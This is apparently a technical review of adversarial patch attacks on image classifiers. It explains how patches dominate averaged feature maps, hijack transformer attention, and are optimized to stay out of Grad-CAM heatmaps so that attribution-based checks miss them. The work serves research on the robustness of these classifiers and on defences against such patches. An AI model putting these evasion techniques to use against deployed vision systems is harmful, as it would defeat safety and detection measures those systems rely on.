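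Averaging can also obscure correct evidence when there is no attack. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the same network classified only 7.2% of the photographs correctly, even though at least one cell ranked the correct class first in 38.9% of them.

### A worked example with 49 cells

Suppose that in every cell of a clean picture the true class's local logit is 1 higher than the target's. A patch then corrupts k cells, so that each of them favours the target by m instead. The target wins if the corrupted cells outweigh the others:

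k·m > 49 − k, or m > (49 − k)/k

| Corrupted cells | Share of the map | Margin each must give the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | more than 48 |
| 4 | 8% | more than 11.3 |
| 9 | 18% | more than 4.4 |
| 16 | 33% | more than 2.1 |
| 25 | 51% | more than 0.96 |

The margin of 1 in the clean cells is arbitrary. If the true class led by 3 everywhere, all the numbers in the last column would triple.

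These margins are only large enough to rank the target first, and high confidence requires much larger ones. For the target's logit to be 10 above the true class's in the final average, it would have to be about 59 above in each of nine corrupted cells.

The averaging step does not prevent a small region from overriding the rest of the image. The last layer replaces negative feature values with zero but sets no maximum. Nine cells with large enough values can therefore outweigh 40 that agree with each other, which would be impossible if each cell had one vote. Pixel brightness is limited, but an attacker can arrange the patch's pixels so that many filters respond strongly at once, and later layers add up those responses.

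The example also suggests why the pasted picture of a real toaster did so much worse than Brown and colleagues' patch. A small toaster probably gives a few cells ordinary local logits, and averaging over the whole map dilutes them. The optimizer can search for patterns that produce much larger local logits.

### Deriving how large the change must be

Yu and colleagues estimated in six steps how strongly a universal patch has to change the last feature map. The clean feature vector of cell i is fᵢ, and the patch changes it by dᵢ, so the patched vector is fᵢ + dᵢ. The target class has weights w_t, and the original class, or source, has weights w_s. The length, or norm, of dᵢ is |dᵢ|.

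1. **The shape of the change.** The change in a cell equals the change in the pixels multiplied by the cell's average gradient along a straight line from the clean picture to the patched one. So far this is exact. Yu and colleagues then substitute the effective receptive field for the average gradient. Since that field is roughly Gaussian, |dᵢ| is largest at the patch and falls off in the same way with distance.

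2. **The condition for success.** The target's logit must exceed the source's. Leaving out the constants b, which are usually small, this means

   Σ [(fᵢ + dᵢ)·w_t − (fᵢ + dᵢ)·w_s] > 0

3. **Dropping the target's clean evidence.** The clean picture gives the target almost no support compared with the source, so fᵢ·w_t is left out:

   Σ [dᵢ·w_t − dᵢ·w_s − fᵢ·w_s] > 0

4. **From products to lengths and angles.** The product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Yu and colleagues assume that w_t is no longer than w_s. Dividing by the length of w_s gives

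   Σ [|dᵢ|·(cos(dᵢ, w_t) − cos(dᵢ, w_s)) − |fᵢ|·cos(fᵢ, w_s)] > 0

5. **Setting the cosines to their limits.** They also assume that w_t and w_s are at right angles. The difference between the first two cosines can then be at most √2, which happens when the change points equally towards the target and away from the source. The last cosine can be at most 1. With both at their limits, the condition becomes

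   √2·Σ|dᵢ| > Σ|fᵢ|

   The average change must therefore be at least 0.71 times the average length of a clean feature vector.

6. **Concentrating the change.** If the change were the same in every cell, 0.71 would be enough everywhere. But a patch's effect is concentrated, so its peak must be higher than its average:

   R = max|dᵢ| / mean|fᵢ| > 0.71 × (peak of the Gaussian pattern / its average over the map)

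For a patch covering 5% of the picture and the measured radius of 71 pixels, Yu and colleagues calculated that R must be more than 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by 0.71 gives a peak about 3.1 times the pattern's average. The total change is then as large as if the patch had changed 16 of the 49 cells by the full peak amount and left the rest alone.

Some of the assumptions are more plausible for certain attacks than for others. Step 1 requires the patch to change the features in nearly the same way for every photograph, which is plausible for a universal patch. Step 3 suits an attack that makes the network label a dog as a "toaster", but not one where the source and target are similar breeds of dog. For step 4, Yu and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose the target freely, but a fixed target has a shorter weight vector than every possible source only if its vector is the shortest of all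 1,000.

The fifth step is the weakest, and it makes the figure of 2.2 an estimate rather than a proved minimum. Setting the difference of cosines to √2 is safe when looking for a minimum, because it makes the attack as efficient as possible. But setting the clean cosine to 1 makes the object's evidence as strong as possible, which raises the minimum. If the clean cosine were 0.3 and the difference 0.9, the bound would fall from 2.2 to about 1.0. Yu and colleagues concede that neither limit is generally reached and rely on the agreement between their estimate and their experiments.

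### Measured feature norms

To test the estimated lower bound of 2.2, Yu and colleagues optimized a LaVAN patch against ResNet-50, pasted it at random positions on ImageNet photographs and measured R in the last feature map. R exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the photographs. This alone doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because a bound of 0.1 would have held at least as often. But the typical ratio was not much higher than 2.2, so the estimate is about the right size.

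They also measured how the ratio changes on the way through the network. Because the earlier maps are detailed and uneven, they used the average change at the centre of the patch here instead of the largest change anywhere:

| Last block with this grid | Change at the patch, relative to the average clean norm |
|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 1.05 |
| 28 by 28 | 1.80 |
| 14 by 14 | 2.98 |
| 7 by 7 | 3.39 |

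The ratio measures the size of the change, not the length of the new feature vector, which matters for reading the first row. If a pasted object replaced one feature vector with another of the same length at right angles to it, the ratio would be 1.41, so a value of 1.05 is not unusual. By contrast, a value of 3.39 means that if the clean vector at that position had average length, the new one must be at least 2.39 times as long as average.

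So the patch seems to gain most of its strength in the middle and later layers. Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason the effect should already be concentrated before the last layer. They treat a convolutional layer as a linear filter and work backwards from its output to its input. The inverse filter typically fades within about one filter width, so a concentrated output suggests a concentrated input. This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps, so the measurements are better evidence.

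The main text doesn't report a ratio for a random patch or a pasted photograph, so we can't tell how much of the 3.39 comes from optimizing the pattern and how much from pasting something conspicuous into the picture.

More recently, *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) found signs of patches even earlier in the network. The method adds up the outputs of all filters at each position in an early feature map, then marks the positions where the total exceeds a given fraction of the maximum, repeating this for many fractions. On 3,334 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the marked positions formed different patterns with and without patches, and the detector identifies patches by the dense clusters they produce. A patch full of sharp edges can trigger many strong responses side by side even if the average change at its centre is unremarkable, so this result is consistent with the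 ratio of 1.05.

The 2026 paper *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* maps the last feature layer of a face-recognition model, showing the sum of the squared values at each position, which is the squared norm of the feature vector there. In its example pictures, the patch appears brighter than the rest of the face. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, though, since a vector three times as long as its neighbours appears nine times as bright.

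### Counting wrong cells

Xiang and colleagues pasted patches covering 3% of the picture onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many cells of a ResNet-50 gave each class the highest score. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean pictures | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
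| Wrong local predictions, patched pictures | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase | 24.5 points | 41.1 points | 40.0 points |
| Wrong final predictions, patched pictures | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

Xiang and colleagues fitted a separate patch to each picture with 500 steps of projected gradient descent, tried five random positions and kept the best result. The patches were therefore not universal, and the attack was also untargeted. The 99.9% does not measure how often a universal patch would succeed, and a universal patch may also affect the cells differently.

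On ImageNet, the patch increased the share of wrong cells by 24.5 points, or about 12 of the 49 cells. About 29 others were already wrong without the patch, and about eight still ranked the correct class first with it. On ImageNette, an average of about 21 of the 49 cells still ranked the correct class first, but the network misclassified nearly every picture.

The number of wrong cells does not show how strongly each one favours the wrong class, so Xiang and colleagues also plotted the local logits above 20 in the patched pictures. They found extremely large values for the wrong class. They conclude that ResNet-50 has two separate weaknesses: its receptive fields are so large that a small patch can reach most cells, and its averaging step lets a few extreme values decide the result.

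### Many cells or a few strong ones

Yu and colleagues emphasize a peak at the patch, while Xiang and colleagues put as much weight on the number of cells affected. A Gaussian pattern produces both. Return to the example in which every clean cell favours the true class by 1, and place the patch over the central cell. Let it push that cell towards the target by 8, and let the push fall off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one cell:

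| Cells | Number | Push towards the target | Resulting margin for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the patch | 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Directly beside it | 4 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Diagonally beside it | 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All others | 36 | less than 0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 |

Thirteen cells now favour the target and 36 still favour the true class, but the margins add up to slightly more than zero, so the target wins. The nine cells at and around the patch account for 78% of the total shift toward the target. A count of cells would show that the patch had flipped about a quarter of the map, much as Xiang and colleagues reported on ImageNet. Measuring norms would instead show a sharp peak. A wider Gaussian, which the 71-pixel radius may indicate, would spread the shift over more cells and lower the peak.

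The same example shows why a corner is a poor place for a patch. When the Gaussian is centred on a corner cell, three quarters of the area around its centre lies outside the picture, so the patch would have to push that cell by about 16 instead of 8 to have the same total effect. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that patches fool ResNets most easily near the centre. A frame around the picture is better placed than a corner patch because it touches all 24 cells on the border of the map, and each would need to favour the target by only slightly more than 1. This may be partly why such thin frames work so well.

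Attacks that change every pixel can succeed without a peak. Karjauv ran projected gradient descent on a whole photograph with "sombrero" as the target, and recorded each cell's prediction as the attack progressed. One cell after another switched to "sombrero" until those cells together outweighed the rest. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect from the sixth step of the derivation when the change is not confined to one region.

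Capping the length of the feature vectors restores much of a network's accuracy, even against patches optimized for the capped network, so the large norms seem to contribute to the attack and not just accompany it. Reducing the receptive field also helps, because it limits how many cells a patch can affect. In a BagNet whose cells depend on 17 by 17 pixels and lie 8 pixels apart, a patch covering 3% of the picture can reach at most 49 of roughly 676 cells. By the formula used above, each of these would have to favour the target by about 13 times the clean margin. That is harder than in ResNet-50 but still possible when the cells are averaged, which is why Xiang and colleagues also replace the averaging step.

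It is still uncertain how much each of the two effects contributes in a real universal patch. Neither group reports what share of the target's final logit comes from each cell. This would be easy to calculate from local logits, since the shares add up exactly.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The derivation assumes a universal patch that is small in both directions, a linear last layer after global average pooling, and cells that depend mainly on nearby pixels. The attack can still work without these assumptions, but the explanation changes.

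A patch fitted to one photograph may not change the features of other photographs in the same way. Even so, capping the feature norms protected ResNet-50 against such patches almost as well as against universal ones. Yu and colleagues say this needs further investigation. A long, narrow patch spreads its effect along its length, so the peak can be lower. In their tests, capping worked slightly less well against a patch four times as wide as it was tall.

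VGG16 has no global average pooling, so its logits are not an average of local logits and the bound does not apply. Patches such as the toaster sticker still fool it. An unusually large feature can presumably dominate a weighted sum as well as an average, but in VGG16 the weight depends on where the patch is.

Even with global average pooling, the split into local logits is exact only if the step from the averaged vector to the logits is linear. Karjauv tested this by giving a ResNet-18 three layers after the average instead of one. Accuracy barely changed (70.5% to 71.4%), but the share of cells on the object where the correct class had the highest logit fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The extra layers apparently rely on combinations of features from different parts of the object, which exist only after averaging.

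In a vision transformer, a cell's final vector may contain information from anywhere in the picture, so it need not describe the cell's surroundings. Some of these networks average their final vectors, so the local logits still add up to the overall logits. In one of them, Swin, Karjauv found the correct class in at least one background cell in 89.2% of photographs. Covering the object reduced this to 35.8%. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Much of the information in Swin's background cells therefore comes from the object, and a patch could affect other cells in the same way.

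In a transformer, a patch can influence the whole picture through attention. The transformer represents each square of the picture by a vector called a token. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and replaces the token's content with the weighted average of the values. If a patch gives its own token a key that matches every query, that token gets most of the weight everywhere, and a single layer copies its value across the whole picture, regardless of distance.

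Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, optimized patches to do exactly this. They placed a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which is one token and 0.5% of the picture, in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and fitted it to each one separately. These are the networks' accuracies:

| Network | Without patch | Patch optimized only to cause errors | Patch also optimized to attract attention |
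|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers because, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge, a corner is a bad position for attacking a ResNet. They also explain why the extra objective helps. In the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore mostly adjusts what the patch's token contains and does little to change how much weight the other tokens give it.

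Universal patches may combine both effects. Hongwei Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the derivation, found in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (2023) that such patches usually give their tokens large norms in the early layers, and that these tokens then attract an abnormal amount of attention. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes much the same mechanism, in which the patch steers the class token, a special token that many transformers use to compute the label.

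Large transformers produce a few extremely large internal values even for ordinary pictures, and *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks seem to exploit them. This observation is not specific to patches, and the effect was weaker in one of the three large models tested.

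## Whether patches work by being salient

Unusually large feature vectors explain how a patch outweighs the rest of the picture, but not why trained networks are vulnerable to this. In 2017, Brown and colleagues suggested that the vulnerability comes from how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label is treated as true in training, so the network has to learn to find the most "salient" item in the frame. They proposed that a patch exploits this by being much more salient than objects in the real world.

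"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) states the belief that patches work by being more salient than real objects. It does not test this directly, but it derives a prediction from it. An object detector labels each object separately, so a toaster patch should make it report a toaster where the patch is, without changing its other labels.

The hypothesis is hard to assess because Brown and colleagues did not define "salient". A salient patch could be one that people notice, one that strongly affects the network's output, or one that an attribution map highlights, and these properties don't always occur together.

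### Noticed by people, or large in effect

Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, measured how often people notice patches. In 102 online questionnaires, participants marked the pictures they thought contained an artificial patch. They marked 93.6% of the pictures with a patch of the Brown type, 37.0% of those with a patch trained to blend into the background, and 12.2% of the untouched pictures. The blended patches covered less than 2% of the picture and made Inception-v3 mislabel it in 99.6% of trials, compared with 56.9% for the Brown type.

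A patch can therefore fool a network without catching a person's eye. People identified Dutta and Zhang's patches only 4.2% of the time, which supports the same conclusion. But both groups fitted their patches to single photographs. A universal patch is more likely to be noticed, because the attacker can't match it to a background they have never seen.

A patch's effect on the output is the change in class scores when the patch replaces the pixels underneath it. Any patch that reliably produces "toaster" has a large effect, so if salience means effect on the output, saying that patches work by being salient is close to saying that they work. The hypothesis is informative only because the patch did far better than the pasted picture of a real toaster, so the network can't be responding to it as just one more toaster in the scene.

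### Karmon and colleagues' gradient test

Karmon and colleagues tested whether the network's gradients seem to locate the source of a misclassification in the patch. They took a patched picture that Inception-v3 misclassified and changed the whole picture, including the patch, in small gradient steps until the network returned the original class. They then summed the absolute changes at each pixel to map how much each part of the picture had changed. They made a second kind of map using steps that lowered the target class's score instead of raising the original class's score.

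In one example, the network labelled a picture of a killer whale "baseball". Much of the repair fell inside the patch, but a lot also fell outside it and emphasized the whale's body. In another, the network labelled a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence, and neither map highlighted the patch much. The steps towards "sports car" mostly changed the front of the car and its surroundings.

Karmon and colleagues then repaired 2,800 pictures, which they made by placing each of 28 universal patches in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs. In each map they looked for the most active window of 42 by 42 pixels, the size of the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. They ranked the windows both by their largest single change and by their total change:

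| Patches | Direction of the steps | Overlap, ranked by largest change | Overlap, ranked by total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network domain | towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Network domain | away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Image domain | towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Image domain | away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

They concluded that the patch is not very salient to the network, at least according to its gradients.

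A window placed at random on a 299-pixel picture would overlap a corner patch of this size about 2.7% of the time. The rates for network-domain patches are well below that, but when measured by total change, the displayable patches contained or touched the most active window about twice as often as chance. Because the count includes only the most active window, a patch could receive several times its share of the repair and still count as a miss if some part of the main object received more. The patch's position in a corner probably also lowers its share of the repair.

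### The easiest repair need not undo the cause

The test finds an easy way to restore the correct classification, but that way need not involve whatever caused the misclassification. This is a bigger problem for the inference than the baseline is.

Imagine a picture with only two pixels, a patch pixel with value p and an object pixel with value x. Suppose the target class leads the original class by

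lead = 8 − (p − 3)² − x

Before the attack, p is 0 and x is 5, so the lead is −6 and the label is correct. An attacker who can change only p does best with p = 3, which raises the lead to 3 and changes the label. The patch pixel is the entire cause of the error. But the lead is highest at p = 3, so its gradient with respect to p is zero there, while its gradient with respect to x is −1. Gradient steps that reduce the lead therefore leave p unchanged and raise x until it passes 8, so a map of this repair would show changes only in the object.

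Something similar probably happens with real patches. Optimization changes the patch's pixels until further small changes bring little improvement, so the gradients at those pixels tend to be small by the end. The effect is probably incomplete, because Karmon and colleagues stopped training at a confidence threshold, and because a patch fitted to many photographs is not at the exact optimum for any one of them.

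Putting the original pixels back is a more direct test of cause. This always restores the original label, because it restores the original picture. Karmon and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that gradients are a poor way to find a patch, but weak evidence that the patch has little influence.

### How Grad-CAM is computed

Grad-CAM is a widely used attribution method that combines gradients with the strength of the features themselves. To make a heatmap for class c, a program

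1. takes a late feature map, in which A_k(i, j) is the value of feature k in cell (i, j),
2. computes the gradient of c's logit with respect to each of these values,
3. averages the gradients of feature k over all cells to get a single weight α_k,
4. adds up the features in each cell with these weights and replaces a negative total with zero, and
5. enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

The fourth step, written out, is

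heat(i, j) = max(0, α₁·A₁(i, j) + α₂·A₂(i, j) + …)

For ResNet-50's last feature map, the heat map is almost the same as the local logits. The network averages each feature over 49 cells, so the gradient for a feature in every cell is the class's weight for that feature divided by 49. The heat in a cell is therefore its local logit without the bias term, divided by 49, with negative values set to zero.

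A Grad-CAM heatmap shows how much evidence for a class each cell contains, while Karmon and colleagues' maps show where small changes would most easily alter the result. A patch can therefore be bright on a Grad-CAM heatmap and barely appear on Karmon and colleagues' maps.

### Patches trained to stay out of the heatmap

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used patches to test whether Grad-CAM shows the true cause of a prediction. Other researchers had already changed attribution maps by adding faint noise to a whole picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this is possible because, in a network that replaces negative values with zero, the score changes continuously with the input but the gradient jumps. A tiny change to the input can therefore alter the map a lot while leaving the score almost the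 same. But noise over the whole picture may also change which evidence the network relies on, so the new map could be correct. A patch changes only a known region, so a reliable map for the wrong class should highlight that region.

Subramanya and colleagues attacked a VGG19 network with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which covered 8.2% of the image, in the top left corner. They fitted a separate patch to each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and picked each target class at random. They computed the heatmap for the target class and measured its "energy ratio", the share of the total heat inside the patch. The ratio was 76.26% for ordinary patches, compared with the 8.2% that a uniform heatmap would give.

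Next they added the heat inside the patch to the loss:

loss = −log P(target) + λ·(share of the heat inside the patch)

The constant λ weights the second term. Patches trained this way had an energy ratio of 6.80%, slightly less than a uniform heatmap would give. The network still returned the target class for 77.88% of the photographs, compared with 99.98% for ordinary patches.

The loss of success was smaller on other networks:

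| Network | Energy ratio, ordinary patch | Energy ratio, hidden patch | Target success, ordinary patch | Target success, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% |

GAIN is a VGG19-based network that its developers trained with object outlines to make its heatmaps more accurate. When Subramanya and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes, it was no harder to deceive than the other networks.

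When any wrong label counted as success, hiding the patch did not make the attack on VGG19 less effective. The energy ratio fell from 50.9% to 2.6%, and the network kept its original label for less than 0.1% of the photographs with either patch. An unusually cold corner might itself reveal a patch, so Subramanya and colleagues also trained patches that encouraged heat in the opposite corner. These had an energy ratio of 15.0% and a target success rate of 83.5%.

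Each of these patches was specific to one photograph. Subramanya and colleagues tested universal patches only on GAIN, with an ordinary patch and a hidden one for each of the 20 classes. Averaged over the classes, the ordinary patches had an energy ratio of 70% and a target success rate of 99% on new pictures. The hidden patches had an average energy ratio of 0.9% and a success rate of 94%. Only the hidden "cow" patch did badly, with a success rate of 34%.

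Two of the ordinary universal patches were exceptions and stayed almost entirely out of the heatmap, although the loss did not reward this. The "bus" patch had an energy ratio of 0.0% and the "potted plant" patch 1.1%, yet they still produced their target classes in 92.6% and 98.7% of cases.

### Why the heatmap can point elsewhere

Part of the explanation is the last step of Grad-CAM, which enlarges a small grid to the size of the picture. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, this treats each cell as a description of the pixels beneath it, even though the cell's receptive field is usually much larger. ResNet-34, like ResNet-50, ends in average pooling and a single linear layer. If the heatmap comes from its last feature map, then most of the evidence for the target is in cells away from the hidden patch, and the patch created that evidence from a distance. The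 heatmap then correctly shows where the evidence is in the feature map but is misleading about which pixels produced it.

Grad-CAM has another source of error on VGG networks, because it gives a feature the same weight at every position and the network's later layers do not. Suppose a feature has the value 5 in both the left and right cells, and the later layers multiply the left value by 2 and the right value by 0. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a heat of 5, although the right cell contributes nothing.

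Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that saliency maps can highlight parts of an image that a trained network cannot use. They permanently set some of the weights in a VGG-like classifier to zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still labelled 66.5% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. They then gave it images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. Grad-CAM and six related methods highlighted the hidden part.

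The only exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature value by its own gradient rather than by an average gradient. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, including a large area that affected the output. So Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that correcting the weights does not solve the problem of matching cells to pixels.

Grad-CAM also explains one logit at a time, but the predicted label depends on which logit is largest. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) argues that Grad-CAM heatmaps can therefore miss manipulated regions. For example, if a patch changes the label mainly by lowering the original class's logit, a heatmap for the target class may not show the patch.

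A heatmap that highlights areas outside the patch may not always be wrong. Subramanya and colleagues argue that the cause must lie inside the patch because the attacker changed nothing else. That is right if "cause" means whatever changed the prediction. But a patch fitted to one photograph might work by making the network treat part of a dog as part of a soccer ball. A heatmap of the evidence for "soccer ball" would then highlight the dog, with some justification. This defence is less convincing for universal patches, which have to work whatever surrounds them.

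### Other tests with a known cause

Dutta and Zhang also checked their hard-to-see patches with Grad-CAM. In about 70% of cases, the hottest point of the map lay outside the patch, even though their loss did not include the heatmap. But the patches cover only 14% of the picture, so a random point would lie outside 86% of the time. The patches therefore attracted the peak about twice as often as chance. By contrast, *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) shows examples in which a ResNet-18's heatmap highlights patches that look like ordinary pictures.

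Researchers can also know the cause in advance by planting it. They alter a few training pictures so that the network learns to output a certain class whenever a small trigger image appears. *What Do You See?* (2020) used such triggers to evaluate attribution methods. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues used them to evaluate 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. One trigger, a smiley face, made the network output "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases. For 100 pictures with a trigger, they measured how well each attribution map matched the trigger's location, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

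Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops, so it measures an effect directly instead of inferring it from gradients. Casper and colleagues did not include plain Grad-CAM. A planted trigger also differs from an adversarial patch because the network learned it during training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes attribution as useful for detecting networks with planted triggers in some tasks, but notes that the triggers usually don't stand out in object detection.

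Subramanya and colleagues' own results also favour occlusion. On GAIN, ordinary single-image patches contained 80.4% of the heat in an occlusion map. Patches trained to avoid Grad-CAM contained 31.6%, which they count as successful hiding, although it is still almost four times the patch's share of the image's area. Occlusion may also have been at a disadvantage, because in its original form the covering box is only 11 by 11 pixels, about 3% of a 64-pixel patch, so most of the patch would stay visible at every step.

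### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The hypothesis that patches work by being salient holds up best if "salient" means having a large effect on the classifier, which the feature norms and local logits make concrete. If it means drawing human attention, the hypothesis fails for patches made for one photograph. If it means standing out in heatmaps, the hypothesis describes most ordinary patches, but patches can succeed without standing out, which is a problem for defences that look for salient regions and mask them.

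None of these experiments tests the other half of the hypothesis, that training with one label per picture makes classifiers vulnerable. The PASCAL VOC results count slightly against it, because photographs in that set can contain several of its classes, and universal patches still made their target the top prediction 99% of the time. But GAIN is built on VGG19, so its weakness may come from earlier training on single labels. Averaging features that have no upper limit could instead explain the weakness, regardless of labels. Training the same network twice on the same photographs, once with a single label each and once with every object labelled, would help to separate the two explanations. If patches of the same size could fool both versions, the number of labels would not be the reason.

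## What features and class images patches contain

Many patches look somewhat like their target class, but they don't seem to work simply as concentrated pictures of it. Ordinary photographs of the target class make very poor patches, and some effective patches mostly show something else.

### Fur, eyes and miniature shapes

Karmon and colleagues found that many of LaVAN's universal patches resembled their target classes, although the loss did not require a recognizable picture. The patches contained fur, eyes and beaks, and some looked like miniature versions of the whole object. The resemblance was clearest in patches limited to displayable colours. A patch with unrestricted pixel values can perhaps activate the network's filters with extreme values alone, while one limited to displayable colours has to use patterns closer to those the network learned from photographs.

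Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, found similar patches on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes. Their patches covered about 14% of the picture. They attacked networks trained in several ways and pasted the strongest patches onto a photograph of a chimpanzee. One patch looked like a police van, and others looked like a ladybug, an orange and a fire salamander. In each case the network labelled the photograph as the thing the patch resembled. They had optimized the patches only to raise the error on the correct class, not to produce any particular label, and imitating another class was apparently an effective way to do this.

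The ladybug is better evidence than the orange because its optimization started from random noise. The optimization for the orange started from a picture in the dataset, and part of that picture may remain.

Both groups also knew which label each patch produced when they judged the resemblance. A beak is much easier to see in a blurry pattern if you already know that the network classifies it as a bird. A stricter test would show people the patches alone and ask them to pick the target from a list, but neither group describes such a test.

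### Easy and hard target classes

Some classes are much easier to produce with a small patch than others. Karmon and colleagues placed their 14 displayable patches on photographs from 40 classes and tabulated a score for every pair of original and target class. Their text calls the scores success rates, while the caption calls them average scores for the target class. The caption is probably right, because the scores average 0.58 over the whole table, although the target class ranked first in 74.1% of trials. These are the averages for eight of the targets:

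| Target | Average over original classes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 0.93 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| tree frog | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| jaguar | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| tiger cat | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| milk can | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| iPod (without photographs of iPods) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| monitor | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| volcano | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The baseball patch scored at least 0.92 on 36 of the 40 original classes, while the volcano patch never reached 0.5. Scores also varied with the original class. On photographs of hatchets and academic gowns, no patch except the baseball scored above 0.07. These differences may be due more to the particular photographs than to their classes, because the test set had only 100 photographs, or two to three per class if the table covers them all.

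Karmon and colleagues conjecture that classes with a local structure, such as baseballs, are easier targets than classes with a global structure, such as volcanoes. A few red stitches on white leather are enough to identify a baseball, but a small area of a volcano's grey slope could belong to any mountain. The table fits this conjecture fairly well. Tree frogs and jaguars have distinctive skin or fur, while monitors and iPods consist largely of plain surfaces.

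The typical size of objects in photographs could explain the same results. Baseballs often appear small, but a volcano usually fills most of the frame, so the network's training images may have included few small volcanoes. Fourteen targets are too few to separate the two explanations easily, and Karmon and colleagues offer theirs only as a guess. A small patch can still produce "volcano", since the network-domain version worked almost everywhere on the gondola photograph.

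### Why a small photograph of the target doesn't work

Photographs of the target class, pasted in without optimization, had little effect as patches against a ResNet-50. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tested randomly chosen photographs at a coverage of about 6%, and the network gave the target class an average probability of 0.0024. Crops from the centres of such photographs did slightly worse, at 0.0018. An even spread of probability over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001.

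Averaging over the whole feature map probably dilutes the little evidence that a small photograph provides, as with the real toaster that Brown and colleagues pasted in as a control.

A well-chosen picture can do much better than the random photographs used for these figures. Yang and colleagues built successful targeted attacks entirely from ready-made textures, but their program chose the textures and positions separately for each attacked photograph.

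Casper and colleagues also tested whether patches work only by being pictures of their target classes. They showed the network each optimized patch by itself, enlarged to fill the picture, and kept the patches that it did not assign to the target class. If the idea were right, these patches should have failed when pasted into a scene. Their effectiveness varied a lot between target classes, but some worked well. When Casper and colleagues printed and photographed the ten best of a further hundred, the network still gave the target class an average probability of 0.31.

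A patch's size complicates this test because the network may classify the same patch differently at full size and when small. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" looked like a crane when it filled the picture, and the network classified it as one. Casper and colleagues noticed that its colours and markings also suggested a pufferfish. They think shrinking the patch may hide the fine details of the crane and leave the pufferfish pattern more prominent.

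### What universal perturbations teach a new network

Something may look like a bird to us without containing much of what a network uses to recognize birds. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using faint perturbations of the whole image rather than patches. They worked mainly with ten broad classes, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", each made up of six ImageNet classes. For each broad class, they computed universal perturbations that made a ResNet-18 predict that class and compared them with ordinary perturbations, each fitted to one image.

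When magnified, the universal perturbations showed recognizable birds, dog heads and mushrooms, while the ordinary ones looked like noise. To find out whether the network responded to the recognizable parts, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of a universal perturbation and tested each one. If the squares differed a lot in strength, they scaled them to be equal. The squares that produced the target class most often also looked most like it.

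The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them, whereas ordinary perturbations dropped to chance level, 10%, after a shift of more than eight pixels. The universal perturbations were optimized in a fixed position, unlike patches that become tolerant of shifts because training moves them around. A pattern that works on many pictures therefore seems to become less dependent on position even without such training.

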